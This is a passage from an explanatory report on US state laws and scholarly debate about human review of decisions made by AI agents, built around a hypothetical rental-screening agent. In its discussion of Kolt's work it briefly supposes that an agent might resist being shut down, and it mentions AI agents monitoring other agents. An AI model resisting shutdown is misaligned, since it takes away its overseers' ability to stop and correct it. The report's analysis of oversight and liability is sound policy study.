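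- **Arizona** requires a medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually and to exercise independent judgement. The rule has applied since 1 July 2026 and does not depend on whether the insurer used AI.
- **Maryland** bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care.
- **Nebraska** prohibits insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial, which leaves more room for a human who merely confirms its output.
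- **Texas** bars automated systems from making an adverse determination, even in part, but permits them for administrative support and fraud detection.

Legislators could write the same rule for landlords, but it would be a bigger change. Before insurers adopted AI, California already required a qualified professional to decide medical necessity, and SB 1120 kept software from replacing that professional. No comparable rule limits who may reject a tenant. A landlord would have to pay someone to examine every rejection, including the many that nobody would have challenged, but that person would see the second pay slip while the flat was still available.

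### Notice without review

Illinois House Bill 3773 amended the state's Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026. It requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal or similar decisions. It prohibits AI uses that have the effect of discriminating on a protected ground, and bars employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. The law applies to nearly every employer in the state, including very small ones. It leaves the Illinois Department of Human Rights to set the timing and form of the notice by rule.

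The law does not entitle anyone to an explanation, a correction or a human review. If an AI hiring agent overlooks one of a candidate's two previous jobs, she learns from the notice that the employer used AI, but she has no right under this law to have the mistake fixed.

The Illinois law has stronger enforcement than the laws with more detailed rights. Someone who thinks AI discriminated against her can file a charge with the department within two years, and the case can go on to the state's Human Rights Commission or a court. Remedies include damages, back pay and an order to hire or reinstate her. Failing to give the notice is itself a civil rights violation. An Illinois worker can bring her own case, unlike a Coloradan whose employer ignores a request for review. However, she has no claim under this law if the decision was wrong but not discriminatory.

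The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), which Governor Ned Lamont signed on 27 May, takes a similar approach to employment. From 1 October 2027, an employer must send a written notice before making an employment decision in which software output is a substantial factor. The notice must name the tool and its purpose, list the categories and sources of personal data, explain how the tool will assess the data, and give contact details. The employer must also tell candidates when they are interacting directly with the tool, for example in a screening chat with an agent, unless this is obvious.

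Accounts of this Act differ on whether it includes human review. Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* (2026) describes adverse-decision explanations, correction rights and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The enacted sections on employment decisions contain none of these. Proskauer (2026) calls the Act narrower than Colorado's, which is closer to the text.

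Under Connecticut's AI law, a job applicant therefore learns which software will assess her. But the state's privacy law excludes her data, so she can't use it to opt out when the notice arrives or to question the result. She could send a missing document to the contact address, and a sensible employer would read it, but no rule requires the employer to do so.

Only Connecticut's attorney general can enforce these duties. For violations up to the end of 2027, the office may first give an employer 60 days to correct the problem. Under the Act, using such a tool is also no defence to a discrimination complaint.

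### Duties on government agencies

New York's LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government) began as the most ambitious attempt to require human review in public administration. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024 barred state agencies from using automated systems for public benefits, or for other functions that materially affect people's rights or welfare, without "continued and operational meaningful human review". Reviewers needed training, an understanding of the system's limitations, and authority to change its decisions. Agencies also had to test their systems at least every two years and stop using any that produced discriminatory results.

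This would have applied to an agent that cut off someone's benefits, whether or not the person complained. But Hochul had agreed with legislators to narrow the Act, and an amendment in February 2025 replaced these provisions before they could have much effect. Agencies must now publish information about the automated tools they use for employment decisions, and the state's Office of Information Technology Services maintains an inventory of AI systems. The Act also protects public employees from losing their jobs or bargaining rights because an agency adopts AI.

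People who lose welfare payments in New York can still demand the hearing that *Goldberg v. Kelly* guarantees, whether a person or a machine made the decision. But a hearing does not replace the human monitoring that the amendment removed, which did not depend on anyone asking for it.

The table compares one law of each design, using the parts of a review right.

| Part | Minnesota privacy law | Colorado Privacy Act | California SB 1120 | Illinois HB 3773 | New York LOADinG Act, as amended |
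|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Profiling that contributes to a significant decision | Profiling that contributes to a significant decision | Proposed denial, delay or change of care on grounds of medical necessity | Use of AI in employment decisions | Agency use of listed systems |
| Notice | Reasons on request | Explanation of the profiling in the privacy notice | Reasons for the denial | Notice that the employer uses AI | Public information about systems |
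| Request | By the person, at any time | By the person, ideally before the decision | None needed | No right to request review | No right to request review |
| Reviewer | Not specified; can be software | None | Licensed physician or other competent professional | None | None |
| Standard of review | Re-evaluation using corrected data | None | Individual history and circumstances | None | None |
| Remedy | New decision if the data was inaccurate | Business stops the profiling | No denial without a human decision; independent review afterwards | Damages, back pay or reinstatement for violations | None for individuals |
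| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general and district attorneys | Two state regulators | State agency, commission and courts, on the worker's own charge | None by individuals |

### The vetoed bills

Virginia nearly became the second state with a right modelled on the Colorado AI Act. House Bill 2094 would have required deployers of high-risk systems to explain adverse decisions, let people correct their data and offer an appeal with human review if technically feasible. The bill was narrower than Colorado's Act because it applied only when the system's output was the principal basis for a decision. It also excluded people acting in an employment context.

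Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025. He argued that its rigid framework would discourage investment and innovation, burden small firms and start-ups in particular, and fail to keep up with the technology. He added that laws already protected people against discrimination and misuse of their data.

That last argument is a reasonable objection to the bill's anti-discrimination duties, but it does not address the case for an appeal. A tenant can lose her home through an error such as the missed pay slip and have no claim under any of the laws Youngkin cited. His argument about cost applies to both parts of the bill, though answering individual appeals may well cost a small firm less than running a risk management programme.

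California's Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have required a human to be involved before employers made certain decisions about workers. Employers could not have relied solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, or to deactivate a contractor's account. If they relied primarily on one, a human reviewer would have had to examine its output and gather other evidence, such as personnel files or witness accounts. An earlier version also let workers appeal, but legislators removed the appeal provision before the final vote.

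Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. He shared the concern about harm to workers but objected that the bill's notice requirements would cover even innocuous tools. He also wanted to see how well the new ADMT regulations worked before adding another law.

The regulations only partly replace SB 7, which the governor vetoed. Because an employer can choose to offer an appeal instead of an opt-out, a worker may lose her job before any human has examined the evidence. SB 7 would have required a human to examine it first. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, returned to the issue in 2026 with Senate Bill 947.

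### Federal preemption

Congress can override state laws, and the Trump administration wants it to override many state AI rules. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The department later joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

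The order mainly targets laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs, and it names Colorado's 2024 ban on algorithmic discrimination. A right to human review doesn't fit that description well, because the landlord's software can produce any output as long as an employee reconsiders the decision. The order's objection to disclosures that violate the First Amendment could matter more. If a court struck down the notice that follows a rejection, the right to review might remain law while few people learned they had it.

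In its legislative framework of March 2026, the administration goes further and asks Congress to stop states from unduly burdening the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it. Choosing tenants is lawful without AI, so a landlord could argue that a duty to offer reviews that applies only when software took part in the decision is such a burden. Supporters could reply that the burden is not undue because a review takes a few minutes of an employee's time. Both the order and the framework would spare states' rules for their own use of AI, including laws like New York's.

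The broadest proposal was a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI or automated decision systems, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. It defined these systems to include software whose score or recommendation materially influences a human decision. The ban would therefore have covered nearly every right described here, including Minnesota's right to question profiling and Colorado's review right. An exception for laws that treat AI and comparable systems alike might have exempted Arizona's rule, because a medical director there must review a denial whether the proposal came from software or a person.

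The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. That September, Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced a bill for a similar five-year ban. Congress has enacted neither ban, and any bill still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the new requirements in Colorado and California begin.

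## Three views on what individual review can do about AI agents

Most of the rights described so far depend on an individual to opt out, ask a question or object to a decision. Scholars were arguing about the value of such rights long before companies had AI agents. Some hold that individual review is a necessary safeguard. Others want oversight that covers the whole system and comes before or during an action. A third group thinks mandatory human review is often the wrong remedy.

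Of the main works discussed below, only a 2025 law review article and official guidance from Singapore deal directly with AI agents. The others are about automated decisions in general, mostly those made by government. Applying their arguments to a landlord's agent is an inference, and it works better for some arguments than for others.

### Review as a necessary safeguard

Software was already ending people's welfare benefits in the 2000s. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) described American agency systems that cut off Medicaid and food stamps, barred travellers from flights and picked out parents for child support collection. Programmers had changed the substance of legal rules, often unintentionally, when they translated them into code. Colorado's benefits system, CBMS, contained such distorted rules. Neither it nor the Texas system recorded the facts and rules behind each step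 of a decision.

Citron did not think more hearings would solve the problem, because a hearing achieves little if the notice gives no proper reasons or the hearing officer assumes that the computer is right. Citron therefore wanted every system to keep an audit trail showing the rules it applied in each "mini-decision" and who had recorded the facts. Hearing officers would receive training on automation bias and have to explain in detail how far they had relied on the computer.

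Citron had simpler, rule-based software in mind, but the idea of a mini-decision also fits AI agents well. For example, the rental agent makes a mini-decision when it chooses which documents count as proof of income.

#### Errors that only the affected person can see

Some errors leave no trace in a system's records. Citron gives the example of information that a person tried to submit, or that the system never asked for. Suppose the landlord's online form has room for only one employer, and an applicant has two jobs. Even an auditor who read the agent's whole log would find nothing wrong, because it would show a correct calculation from a complete form. The applicant would see at once that her second job was missing.

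Huq (2020), a critic of review rights, describes in *A Right to a Human Decision* the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her in error. The mistake was discovered only when one official made the effort to check the result. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who first told the story, used it to show how unfair such systems can be.

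#### Dignity

A second reason for review applies even when the person loses. Someone who can put her case to a person with the power to change the decision has been treated as more than an entry in a file. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, and that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be counted. For instance, a rental applicant's income may have dropped last year because she was caring for a dying parent, and a landlord's formula does not account for that.

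Citron argued on similar grounds that agencies should not automate policies that let people plead extenuating circumstances, because software cannot anticipate them. That reason is weaker now, because the software of 2008 applied fixed rules, whereas an agent built on a language model can read the applicant's letter about her parent and take it into account. The moral claim that someone who can answer for the decision should be the one to weigh such a letter still holds, but it is now more about responsibility than about what software can do.

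#### Records and incentives

A business that expects challenges has a reason to keep good records and to avoid software it cannot explain. Challenges may also help people who never complain. According to Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which concerns government systems, a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run.

Citron saw that courts might undervalue this benefit when they apply the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Deciphering a computer system is expensive, so it rarely looks worthwhile in a single case. Suppose an expert charges $20,000 to find out why the rental agent misreads pay slips, and each wrongful rejection costs an applicant $500. The investigation costs far more than it saves one applicant, but it saves $50,000 if the agent would otherwise wrongly reject another 100 people. Citron wanted the test to count those future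 benefits, for example when a child abruptly loses Medicaid because of a software fault.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, extend the case to decisions by private companies. They argue for an individual right in addition to rules for whole systems, which American proposals concentrated on at the time. One of their models is the Fair Credit Billing Act, which lets a cardholder dispute a charge on her statement. Private companies have handled individual challenges under this law for decades, and a card issuer may not try to collect the disputed amount until it has investigated.

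In a comment to Colorado's rulemakers, summarised in Contestability, Kerry Thornhill asks for similar protection against avoidable harm during a review. Thornhill also distinguishes the factors that produced a system's output from the organisation's reasons for acting on it. Suppose an employer requires twelve months of relevant experience and credits a candidate with four. If the candidate learns this, she can question the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or the conclusion it drew.

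This distinction becomes awkward when an agent acts alone. If nobody at the landlord's office looked at the application, the landlord's only reason for the rejection was the agent's output. The employee who reviews the case may be the first person to consider whether there is any other reason for it.

Other current advocates worry that the right will be too easy to avoid. EPIC and its partners called Colorado's proposed rules a positive step but warned that deployers could use some provisions to evade their responsibilities. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. With such a right, a tenants' association might challenge how an agent treats all applicants with two jobs, without any one applicant having to discover the pattern.

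#### The reply

An opponent who accepts nearly all of this can still object that individual review starts too late and in too few cases. It helps only people who know that something went wrong and are willing to complain. The legislature could also make the records available without granting a right to review, by requiring deployers to keep logs and letting a regulator inspect them.

This reply is convincing about logs but weaker about missing information. A regulator who inspects the landlord's records will not find the job that the form left out. Citron's proposals also partly answer the objection, since they combine individual hearings with quality control that does not rely on the parties to find every fault.

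### Oversight before and during the action

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world and concluded that they depend on people doing things that, on the evidence, people mostly cannot do reliably. A further argument is that, even if human overseers performed well, officials and suppliers could use a legally required human check to defend a system they should never have adopted, and could blame the checker when something goes wrong.

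In Green's example, Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced an incorrect match. The police chief and the companies that supplied the technology blamed the human investigators. Green assigns more of the responsibility to the chief and the companies, because they had put into use a system that the chief himself admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

A landlord could use a review right in the same way. If asked why an agent rejects people without supervision, the landlord could answer that anyone unhappy with a rejection can ask for a human to review it. If an overworked reviewer then confirms a bad rejection, the reviewer seems to be at fault, even though someone else chose the agent and decided how many staff would check its work.

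Extending Green's argument to appeals is an inference, because Green defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a prediction or decision, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score. Review on appeal has an advantage over this kind of oversight, since the person appealing can supply new information and tell the reviewer where to look. The argument about blame applies to both kinds of review.

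#### Approval of the whole system

Green's alternative, institutional oversight, has two stages. First, an agency that wants to use an algorithm must justify it in writing:

- The use must not cross a red line. Green would ban police facial recognition outright, for example, because greater accuracy would not cure the injustice.
- The agency must consider how much human discretion the decision needs, and how far tests have shown the algorithm to be trustworthy.
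- If people are to work with the algorithm or oversee it, experiments must show that they can, and that the combination improves decisions.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and may not use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it.

Under the test of discretion and trustworthiness, software can do most of the work if the task needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. Humans should decide alone if the task needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, Green would leave the decision mainly to humans unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps.

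An AI agent complicates this scheme because it moves within minutes between tasks that need hardly any discretion, such as adding up pay slips, and tasks that need quite a lot, such as deciding whether a gap in someone's rental history should count against her. A landlord who applied Green's test would have to examine the agent's steps separately, and might let it do the arithmetic but not judge the gap.

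Green's proposal is also designed for government, whose choices the public has a claim to approve. No comparable body exists to approve a private landlord's choices. California's risk assessments come closest, but the business approves its own assessment.

#### Why agents are hard to supervise

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2025) is about AI agents themselves. It starts from the economics and law of delegation, which deal with how one person can control another who acts on her behalf. An employer can offer a bonus, watch the work, and punish or dismiss someone who misbehaves. Kolt finds that each of these methods works less well on AI agents.

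Incentives mostly fail because money does not motivate an AI agent by default. They are also meant to deter a human agent who may put her own interests first, whereas an AI agent often causes harm because it cannot do the task, as when a customer service agent misstates the company's policy in an unfamiliar situation. Designers could give an AI agent interests of its own so that it would respond to rewards, but this might create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to control.

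Monitoring fast-moving agents takes substantial resources, and some of their decisions are hard to evaluate. Close human supervision also defeats the purpose of delegating the work. A company can use other AI agents to monitor the first, which Kolt calls promising but potentially perilous, since the monitoring agents can fail in the same ways. Agents may also pass tasks to other agents, which gives a supervisor more than one system to follow and perhaps stop.

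Punishment does not deter software that values neither money nor freedom. Shutting an agent down may be impractical if a business depends on it or if the agent can resist.

Kolt's remedies therefore focus on the people and companies around the agent. They include identifiers that show when an AI agent has taken part in an activity, real-time tracking, logs, and better access to the underlying models for outside auditors. Kolt would place liability on those best able to prevent harm and pay for it.

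The article also explains that an agent can reliably do what its user wants and still act at the expense of others. The rental agent might satisfy the landlord completely, because it let the flat within minutes to someone who pays on time. Only the rejected applicant lost anything, and a law that requires only that agents obey their users would not protect her.

#### What official guidance asks for

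Singapore published guidance on AI agents in January 2026. Its digital ministry, MDDI, announced the guidance at the World Economic Forum in Davos (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The ministry's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed the framework. According to Fintech News Singapore, it recommends that organisations choose suitable uses for agents, limit their autonomy, test them, restrict them to approved services and require human approval for irreversible actions such as payments.

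IMDA's framework warns that automation bias becomes a bigger concern as agents become more capable, and it tells organisations to audit their human oversight regularly. That includes testing whether approval screens work. The framework is guidance, so it gives a rejected applicant no rights.

Singapore's framework and Kolt's proposals contain several of the controls below. Others, such as stop functions and incident reports, are common in similar proposals. None of these controls requires someone to complain first.

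| Control | How it works | In the rental case |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | The agent can open only certain files, use only approved services and take only certain actions | It may sort applications and draft emails but cannot reject anyone |
| Approval for irreversible steps | The agent pauses until a person agrees | An employee confirms each offer before the agent sends it |
| Monitoring | People or software watch the agent's work and look for unusual patterns | The landlord gets an alert if the agent rejects nearly everyone with more than one employer |
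| Stop function | Someone can halt the agent and any tasks it has started | An employee stops it before it makes the next offer |
| Logs | The system records each step and the data behind it | The record shows that the agent counted one pay slip and ignored the other |
| Incident reports | The deployer reports serious failures to its supplier or a regulator | The supplier learns of the fault and warns other landlords |

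Unlike an appeal, these controls can prevent a wrongful rejection while the flat is still free. Finding a pattern through monitoring could also protect hundreds of applicants who would never have complained.

Their value depends on details, though. Having an employee approve the offer would not have helped the first applicant, because the employee would have seen the second applicant's name and no sign of a mistake. Monitoring would have caught the fault only if someone had thought to compare people with one employer to people with two. As Kolt points out, monitoring can identify problems but does not prevent or penalise them.

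#### The reply

The deployer usually decides where to put these controls, and it has good reason to guard against errors that cost it money, such as a payment to the wrong account. But a landlord loses almost nothing from a mistaken rejection if another suitable tenant is waiting. If no rule requires otherwise, the landlord may therefore require approval for every offer but let the agent reject applicants without it.

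Regulators could answer this by choosing the checkpoints themselves, as California did for health insurers' denials of care. But checks on a whole system can still leave individual errors uncorrected. A test might show that the agent calculates income correctly for 99.5% of applicants, which would satisfy most auditors. The applicant with two pay slips may be among the other 0.5%, and the test gives her no way to get her case corrected. This is the main reason to combine system checks with the individual right that Kaminski and Urban propose.

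### Human review as the wrong remedy

Huq asks whether people should have a right to a human decision at all. The article covers government decisions in fields such as bail or welfare, where an agency makes many similar decisions and has enough past data to predict outcomes. Huq considers several possible grounds for such a right, including accuracy and the chance to take part and give reasons, and finds that none supports a general right.

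Huq also observes that humans are already involved in every machine decision, because they select the data and define the goal. On this account, people who demand a human decision are asking for a human to act at a particular stage. State review rights add another human at the end of the process.

#### Review can add errors

The central argument is that a reviewer will correct some wrong decisions and overturn some right ones, so review reduces errors only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes.

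Suppose an agent rejects 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. A hundred applicants ask for review, of whom 20 were wrongly rejected. The reviewer reverses 15 of those 20 rejections, but she also reverses 20 of the 80 correct ones because she feels sorry for the applicants. The number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 55.

Huq borrows the phrase "undue process" for procedure that does more harm than good. Huq argues that for every Catherine Taylor who deserves relief, there may be an undeserving "Elizabeth Taylor" who also appeals, and the reviewer cannot easily tell them apart. Wrong reversals also harm people, because a welfare payment to someone who does not qualify could have gone to someone who does, and a flat can go to only one household.

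The people who appeal will also not be a representative sample of those whom the system failed. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq discusses the International Baccalaureate, which cancelled its exams in 2020 and gave 175,000 students grades estimated partly from past data. Wealthier families would probably have used individual appeals more. If the original estimates also favoured wealthier schools, the appeals would have widened the gap between richer and poorer students.

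Appeals could be limited to people who narrowly missed the threshold, since their cases are the most likely to be wrong, but Huq doubts that even this compromise would work. With AI agents, it could also deny people an appeal because the error was large. The rental agent counted only one of the applicant's two pay slips, so her recorded income may be far below the minimum, and she would then have no right to appeal.

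#### Dignity again

Huq does not accept that human decisions respect people more. A welfare applicant may have to let a powerful stranger examine her failings, and the stranger may dislike her, so she might well prefer an impersonal process. Software designed to explain the decision may also do so better than an official. Huq suspects that the rest of the case for human decisions is a preference for dealing with a human, which later generations may not share.

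Huq's point is a much stronger objection to compulsory interviews than to an optional appeal. A rejected tenant may not want to discuss her finances with the landlord's staff, but state review rights do not force her to, because she decides whether to ask for a review.

#### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq tentatively suggests a different right, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, this right would require that the system not depend on flawed training data and that it meet common industry standards of performance. The essay in Psyche proposes enforcing the right through mandatory audits or an ombudsman rather than individual lawsuits.

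The case of Michigan's unemployment agency shows why one might prefer audits to individual appeals. Between 2013 and 2015, the agency's MiDAS system labelled 40,195 claims as fraudulent, and roughly 85% of those labels were false. The agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million, because state law imposes heavy penalties for fraud. Correcting the mistakes through individual appeals would have taken some 34,000 separate cases, while one competent audit could have exposed the fault behind them.

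Huq and Green both want someone to examine the system as a whole. Green would do it before an agency adopts the system, while Huq is more optimistic about what machines can do afterwards.

#### The business case

Businesses make the more practical argument that they adopt agents to save time and labour, and that each review reduces those savings. A landlord who holds a flat while an applicant appeals loses rent every day.

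In its October comments on Colorado's interim draft, the US Chamber of Commerce did not oppose human review itself. Crenshaw argued that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, and that the detailed rules go too far. The Chamber also objected to giving people their exact scores, which it said could expose proprietary methods and help fraudsters work out how a model reaches its results. The same concern applies to agents, since an applicant who knows exactly how an agent reads pay slips could forge more convincing ones.

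Businesses also argue that existing law already discourages careless decisions. Governor Youngkin made a similar argument when he vetoed Virginia's bill. Kolt, who does not argue against review rights, describes how liability could work for AI agents. American agency law holds people liable for harm caused by their negligence in choosing, training or supervising their agents, and lawmakers could adopt a comparable rule for AI agents. Under such a rule, a business could choose the cheapest effective precaution, which might be better software rather than a team of reviewers.

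This would work well for some mistakes. If a finance agent sends a customer's money to the wrong account, the customer has lost a definite sum and probably has a legal claim. The rejected tenant usually has neither a definite loss nor a claim. The landlord had no contract with her and may generally turn people away by mistake, unless the law forbids the reason. Kolt adds that negligence law limits liability to foreseeable harm, which may work poorly for unpredictable agents.

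#### The reply

The case for machine accuracy rests on predictions about who will commit another crime or fail to appear in court. For these predictions, the reviewer often has no better information than the software. The pay slip error, by contrast, has a right answer that anyone can check, and the applicant can point to the evidence. A reviewer who looks at the second slip is unlikely to make the decision worse.

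Huq's comparison also assumes a well-calibrated system. Human decision-makers who worked with MiDAS wrongly alleged fraud in about 44% of cases, a high rate but roughly half that of the software alone. Someone who receives a rejection cannot tell whether it came from a well-calibrated agent or one as error-prone as MiDAS.

An audit might persuade the landlord to repair the agent, and the next applicant with two jobs would then get a fair decision, but the first applicant would still have no flat and no answer. But those who defend review on moral grounds have to admit that reviewers are fallible. Solove and Matsumi themselves say that humans often review the output of algorithms badly.

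### Where the facts matter

Part of this dispute is over whether a person deserves an answer from a human even when the answer changes nothing, which is a question of values that no study can settle. The rest depends largely on three factual questions.

1. Do the laws reach what agents do? A right to review needs an event that the law recognises. The rejection of a tenant is one, but an agent also decides whose message to answer first and which document to open. If most of the harm comes from steps like these, permissions and monitoring will matter more than appeals. If the harm usually ends in a denial that the law covers, a reviewer can work back from the denial to the faulty step.

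2. Does review come in time to undo the harm? An appeal that takes 45 days may restore a benefit payment in full and do nothing for someone who needed a flat last week. The more of an agent's actions a deployer can reverse or suspend, the stronger the case for review afterwards. Irreversible actions favour approval in advance, which is why Singapore's guidance singles them out.

3. Do people appeal, and do reviewers correct errors? If hardly anyone asks for review, it will reveal few faults in the system and give deployers little reason to prevent them. If many people ask but reviewers overturn good decisions as readily as bad ones, Huq's objection succeeds. The right does most good where the people with real grievances come forward and the reviewer looks at the evidence they bring.

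## Which actions of AI agents the laws reach

The rental agent works in many small steps, and an applicant gets a right to review only if the law treats at least one of them as a decision about her. Under both the Colorado ADMT Act and California's ADMT regulations, this depends on five questions:

1. Does the agent process personal data?
2. Does it make, or help to make, a decision about a person?
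3. Is the decision in a listed field, such as housing or employment?
4. Does the agent's output carry enough weight in the decision?
5. Does an exclusion apply?

### Personal data and decisions about people

Nearly every agent that deals with the public processes personal data, and so do many that don't. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules count deleting personal data as processing, along with collecting, using, storing, disclosing, analyzing and modifying it. A coding agent that deletes a customer database therefore meets the first condition, even if its owner never meant it to handle customers' records.

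The second question rules out many more agent actions. The text that the Colorado General Assembly passed defines ADMT as technology that generates predictions, recommendations, classifications, rankings, scores or other information that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The coding agent may harm a customer by deleting her records, but it does not use information about her to make a decision about her.

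### What the word "action" adds

Colorado defines a consequential decision as "a decision, determination, or action" about a person. Its 2024 Act mentioned only decisions, as California's regulations do. The extra words could help people affected by agents, which often act without anyone recording a decision. Suppose a property manager's agent finds an unpaid fee and closes a tenant's online account, so she cannot renew her lease before the deadline. Closing the account was an action that affected her access to housing, though the manager might say that nobody decided to refuse the renewal.

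However, the Act omits "action" from some definitions where it would matter. It defines ADMT by reference to a "decision, judgment, or determination", and it defines an adverse outcome, which triggers the right to review, as "a decision" that denies, ends or reduces something. A deployer could argue that an agent's unplanned action can be a consequential decision without producing an adverse outcome. A court would have good reason to reject this argument, because accepting it would leave the word "action" with almost no effect on the right to review. But the Act does not settle the point, and the argument is strongest when an agent has made a mistake, such as closing the wrong account.

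A deployer could also argue, less convincingly, that the agent isn't ADMT because it closed an account rather than producing information. But the agent must have classified the tenant as owing a fee before it closed the account, and the Act lists classifications among the outputs it covers. The tenant would need the agent's log or the manager's disclosure to prove this.

California's definition of ADMT fits agents more easily, because it covers technology that replaces human decision-making and doesn't require a particular kind of output. But its definition of a significant decision is narrower. Privacy World explains that the decision must result in a listed service or opportunity being provided or denied. Zweifel-Keegan contrasts this with Colorado, where the decision can concern access, eligibility, selection or compensation, and sometimes price or other terms. If an agent moves a housing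 applicant to the bottom of a waiting list, she could argue in Colorado that it has restricted her access to a home, but in California she may have no claim until someone refuses her a home.

### Listed fields and the weight of the output

Agents can do serious harm outside the fields the two states list. An agent might cancel someone's flight to a funeral or close an email account with ten years of correspondence. The person affected may lose more than a rejected rental applicant does, but neither state's ADMT rules give them a right to review.

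When an agent acts alone in a field the laws list, its output is the decision, so both states' laws cover it. It is harder to tell whether they cover an agent that prepares files for an employee.

Suppose the landlord no longer lets the agent reject anyone. The agent now writes a one-page summary of each application, and an employee decides. One summary lists only one of an applicant's two pay slips. The employee compares the income it shows with the required minimum and rejects the applicant.

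The error and its result are the same here, but Colorado excludes ADMT used to summarise or organise information for human review, unless it produces a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. The landlord could argue that the agent only summarised the file. That argument would fail if the summary included "income below minimum", because the agent would have classified the applicant.

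In California, an employee who relied on the summary and never opened the file has probably not analysed the other relevant information, so the decision would lack human involvement and the regulations would apply. Colorado's threshold is usually lower, but its exclusion could leave this applicant with fewer rights there than in California.

### Colorado's exclusions

Some of Colorado's exclusions stop applying when an activity affects who gets a home, a job or a loan, but others have no such limit in their wording.

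| Excluded activity or tool | Does the exclusion still apply if the agent affects who gets a home, job or loan? |
|---|---|
| Low-stakes and routine tasks, such as scheduling and customer service triage | No |
| Narrow procedural tasks and data processing | No |
| Advertising, search and content moderation | Yes, as written |
| Cybersecurity and system reliability | Yes, as written |
| Fraud prevention | Yes, as written |
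| Chat tools whose use policy forbids consequential decisions | No, if someone configured or intended the tool for such decisions |

#### Routine tasks

Customer service triage means sorting messages by urgency or subject. An agent that answers a question about parking before one about a broken tap has not made a consequential decision. But if the landlord gives each flat to the first qualified person who replies, an agent that leaves one applicant's reply unopened until evening has helped determine who gets the flat. The exclusion for triage should then no longer apply.

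Scheduling also counts as routine only if it does not materially influence selection. A hiring agent might offer a candidate a single interview slot during her current job's working hours, then mark her as absent and drop her application. That would not be "routine scheduling", even if the employer called it that, because it removed her from consideration.

The exclusion also covers the communication of decisions. The rejection email is therefore not a consequential decision in itself, but the rejection still is.

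#### Search and content moderation

The Act excludes search and content moderation, whatever their effects. If an agent mistakes a "flat wanted" post for spam and removes it, the person who wrote it cannot demand a review, even if the post was her best chance of finding a home. An employer might also argue that an agent that finds ten candidates in a database of thousands is a search tool. The candidates it missed could reply that it ranked or selected people, which is the kind of influence the Act is meant to cover.

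Businesses asked California for a similar exclusion for "search term software", so that recruiters could narrow a pool of candidates by keyword. The California Privacy Protection Agency refused. The agency said that it was unclear what such software would include, and that the ADMT requirements would apply if a business used the software to make a significant decision without human involvement.

Colorado excludes calculators, databases and firewalls outright, while California excludes a similar list of tools only when they do not replace a human decision. One commenter on California's rules argued that they should not cover a company that decides something solely with a calculator, even if doing so is unwise. The agency kept the condition to stop businesses from using the list to get around the rules. A landlord would struggle in either state to argue that the rental agent is just a calculator,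 because the agent also chooses which documents to count.

#### Cybersecurity

Suppose an employer's security agent notices a login from an unusual place and locks a worker out of the company's systems. She misses two shifts and loses the pay. The Act excludes "activities relating to technologies used for cybersecurity", so she probably has no right to have the lockout reviewed. If the employer then dismisses her because of the alert, she could argue that the dismissal is a separate decision about her employment. The employer would answer that "relating to" is broad enough to cover the dismissal.

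#### Fraud prevention

The fraud exclusion also begins with the phrase "activities relating to technologies used for", and its examples end with "monitoring, and reporting controls required under state or federal law". It is unclear whether "required under state or federal law" limits the whole exclusion or only the last examples. Deployers will prefer the second reading, which makes the exclusion wider.

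On that reading, the exclusion could remove cases from fields that the Act covers. If the rental agent rejected an applicant because it flagged her second pay slip as forged, the landlord could call the rejection fraud prevention. A system like Michigan's MiDAS, which wrongly labelled tens of thousands of unemployment claims as fraudulent, might also be excluded, although public benefits are a listed field. People wrongly suspected of fraud often have documents that would clear them, so a human review could help them a great deal.

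#### Chat tools

Many agents run on general-purpose chat assistants. Colorado excludes technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to inform them, make recommendations, answer questions or generate other content. The exclusion applies only if nobody has marketed, configured or intended the technology for use in a consequential decision, and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its content in such a decision.

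A supplier can meet the second condition by adding a sentence to its terms. But a landlord who configures the assistant to screen tenants fails the first condition regardless of those terms, and so owes applicants a review.

The exclusion also describes tools that provide content and does not mention tools that take actions. An assistant that explains the landlord's income rule fits this description, but an agent that applies the rule and rejects someone goes beyond it.

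A website assistant that wrongly tells a visitor she earns too little to apply is harder to classify. If she believes it and leaves, she loses her chance at the flat, but the landlord has no application to reconsider. The landlord could claim the exclusion if the assistant was meant only to answer questions. If the landlord set it up to turn unsuitable people away, the exclusion should not apply, though the visitor would be unlikely to find out what it was set up to do.

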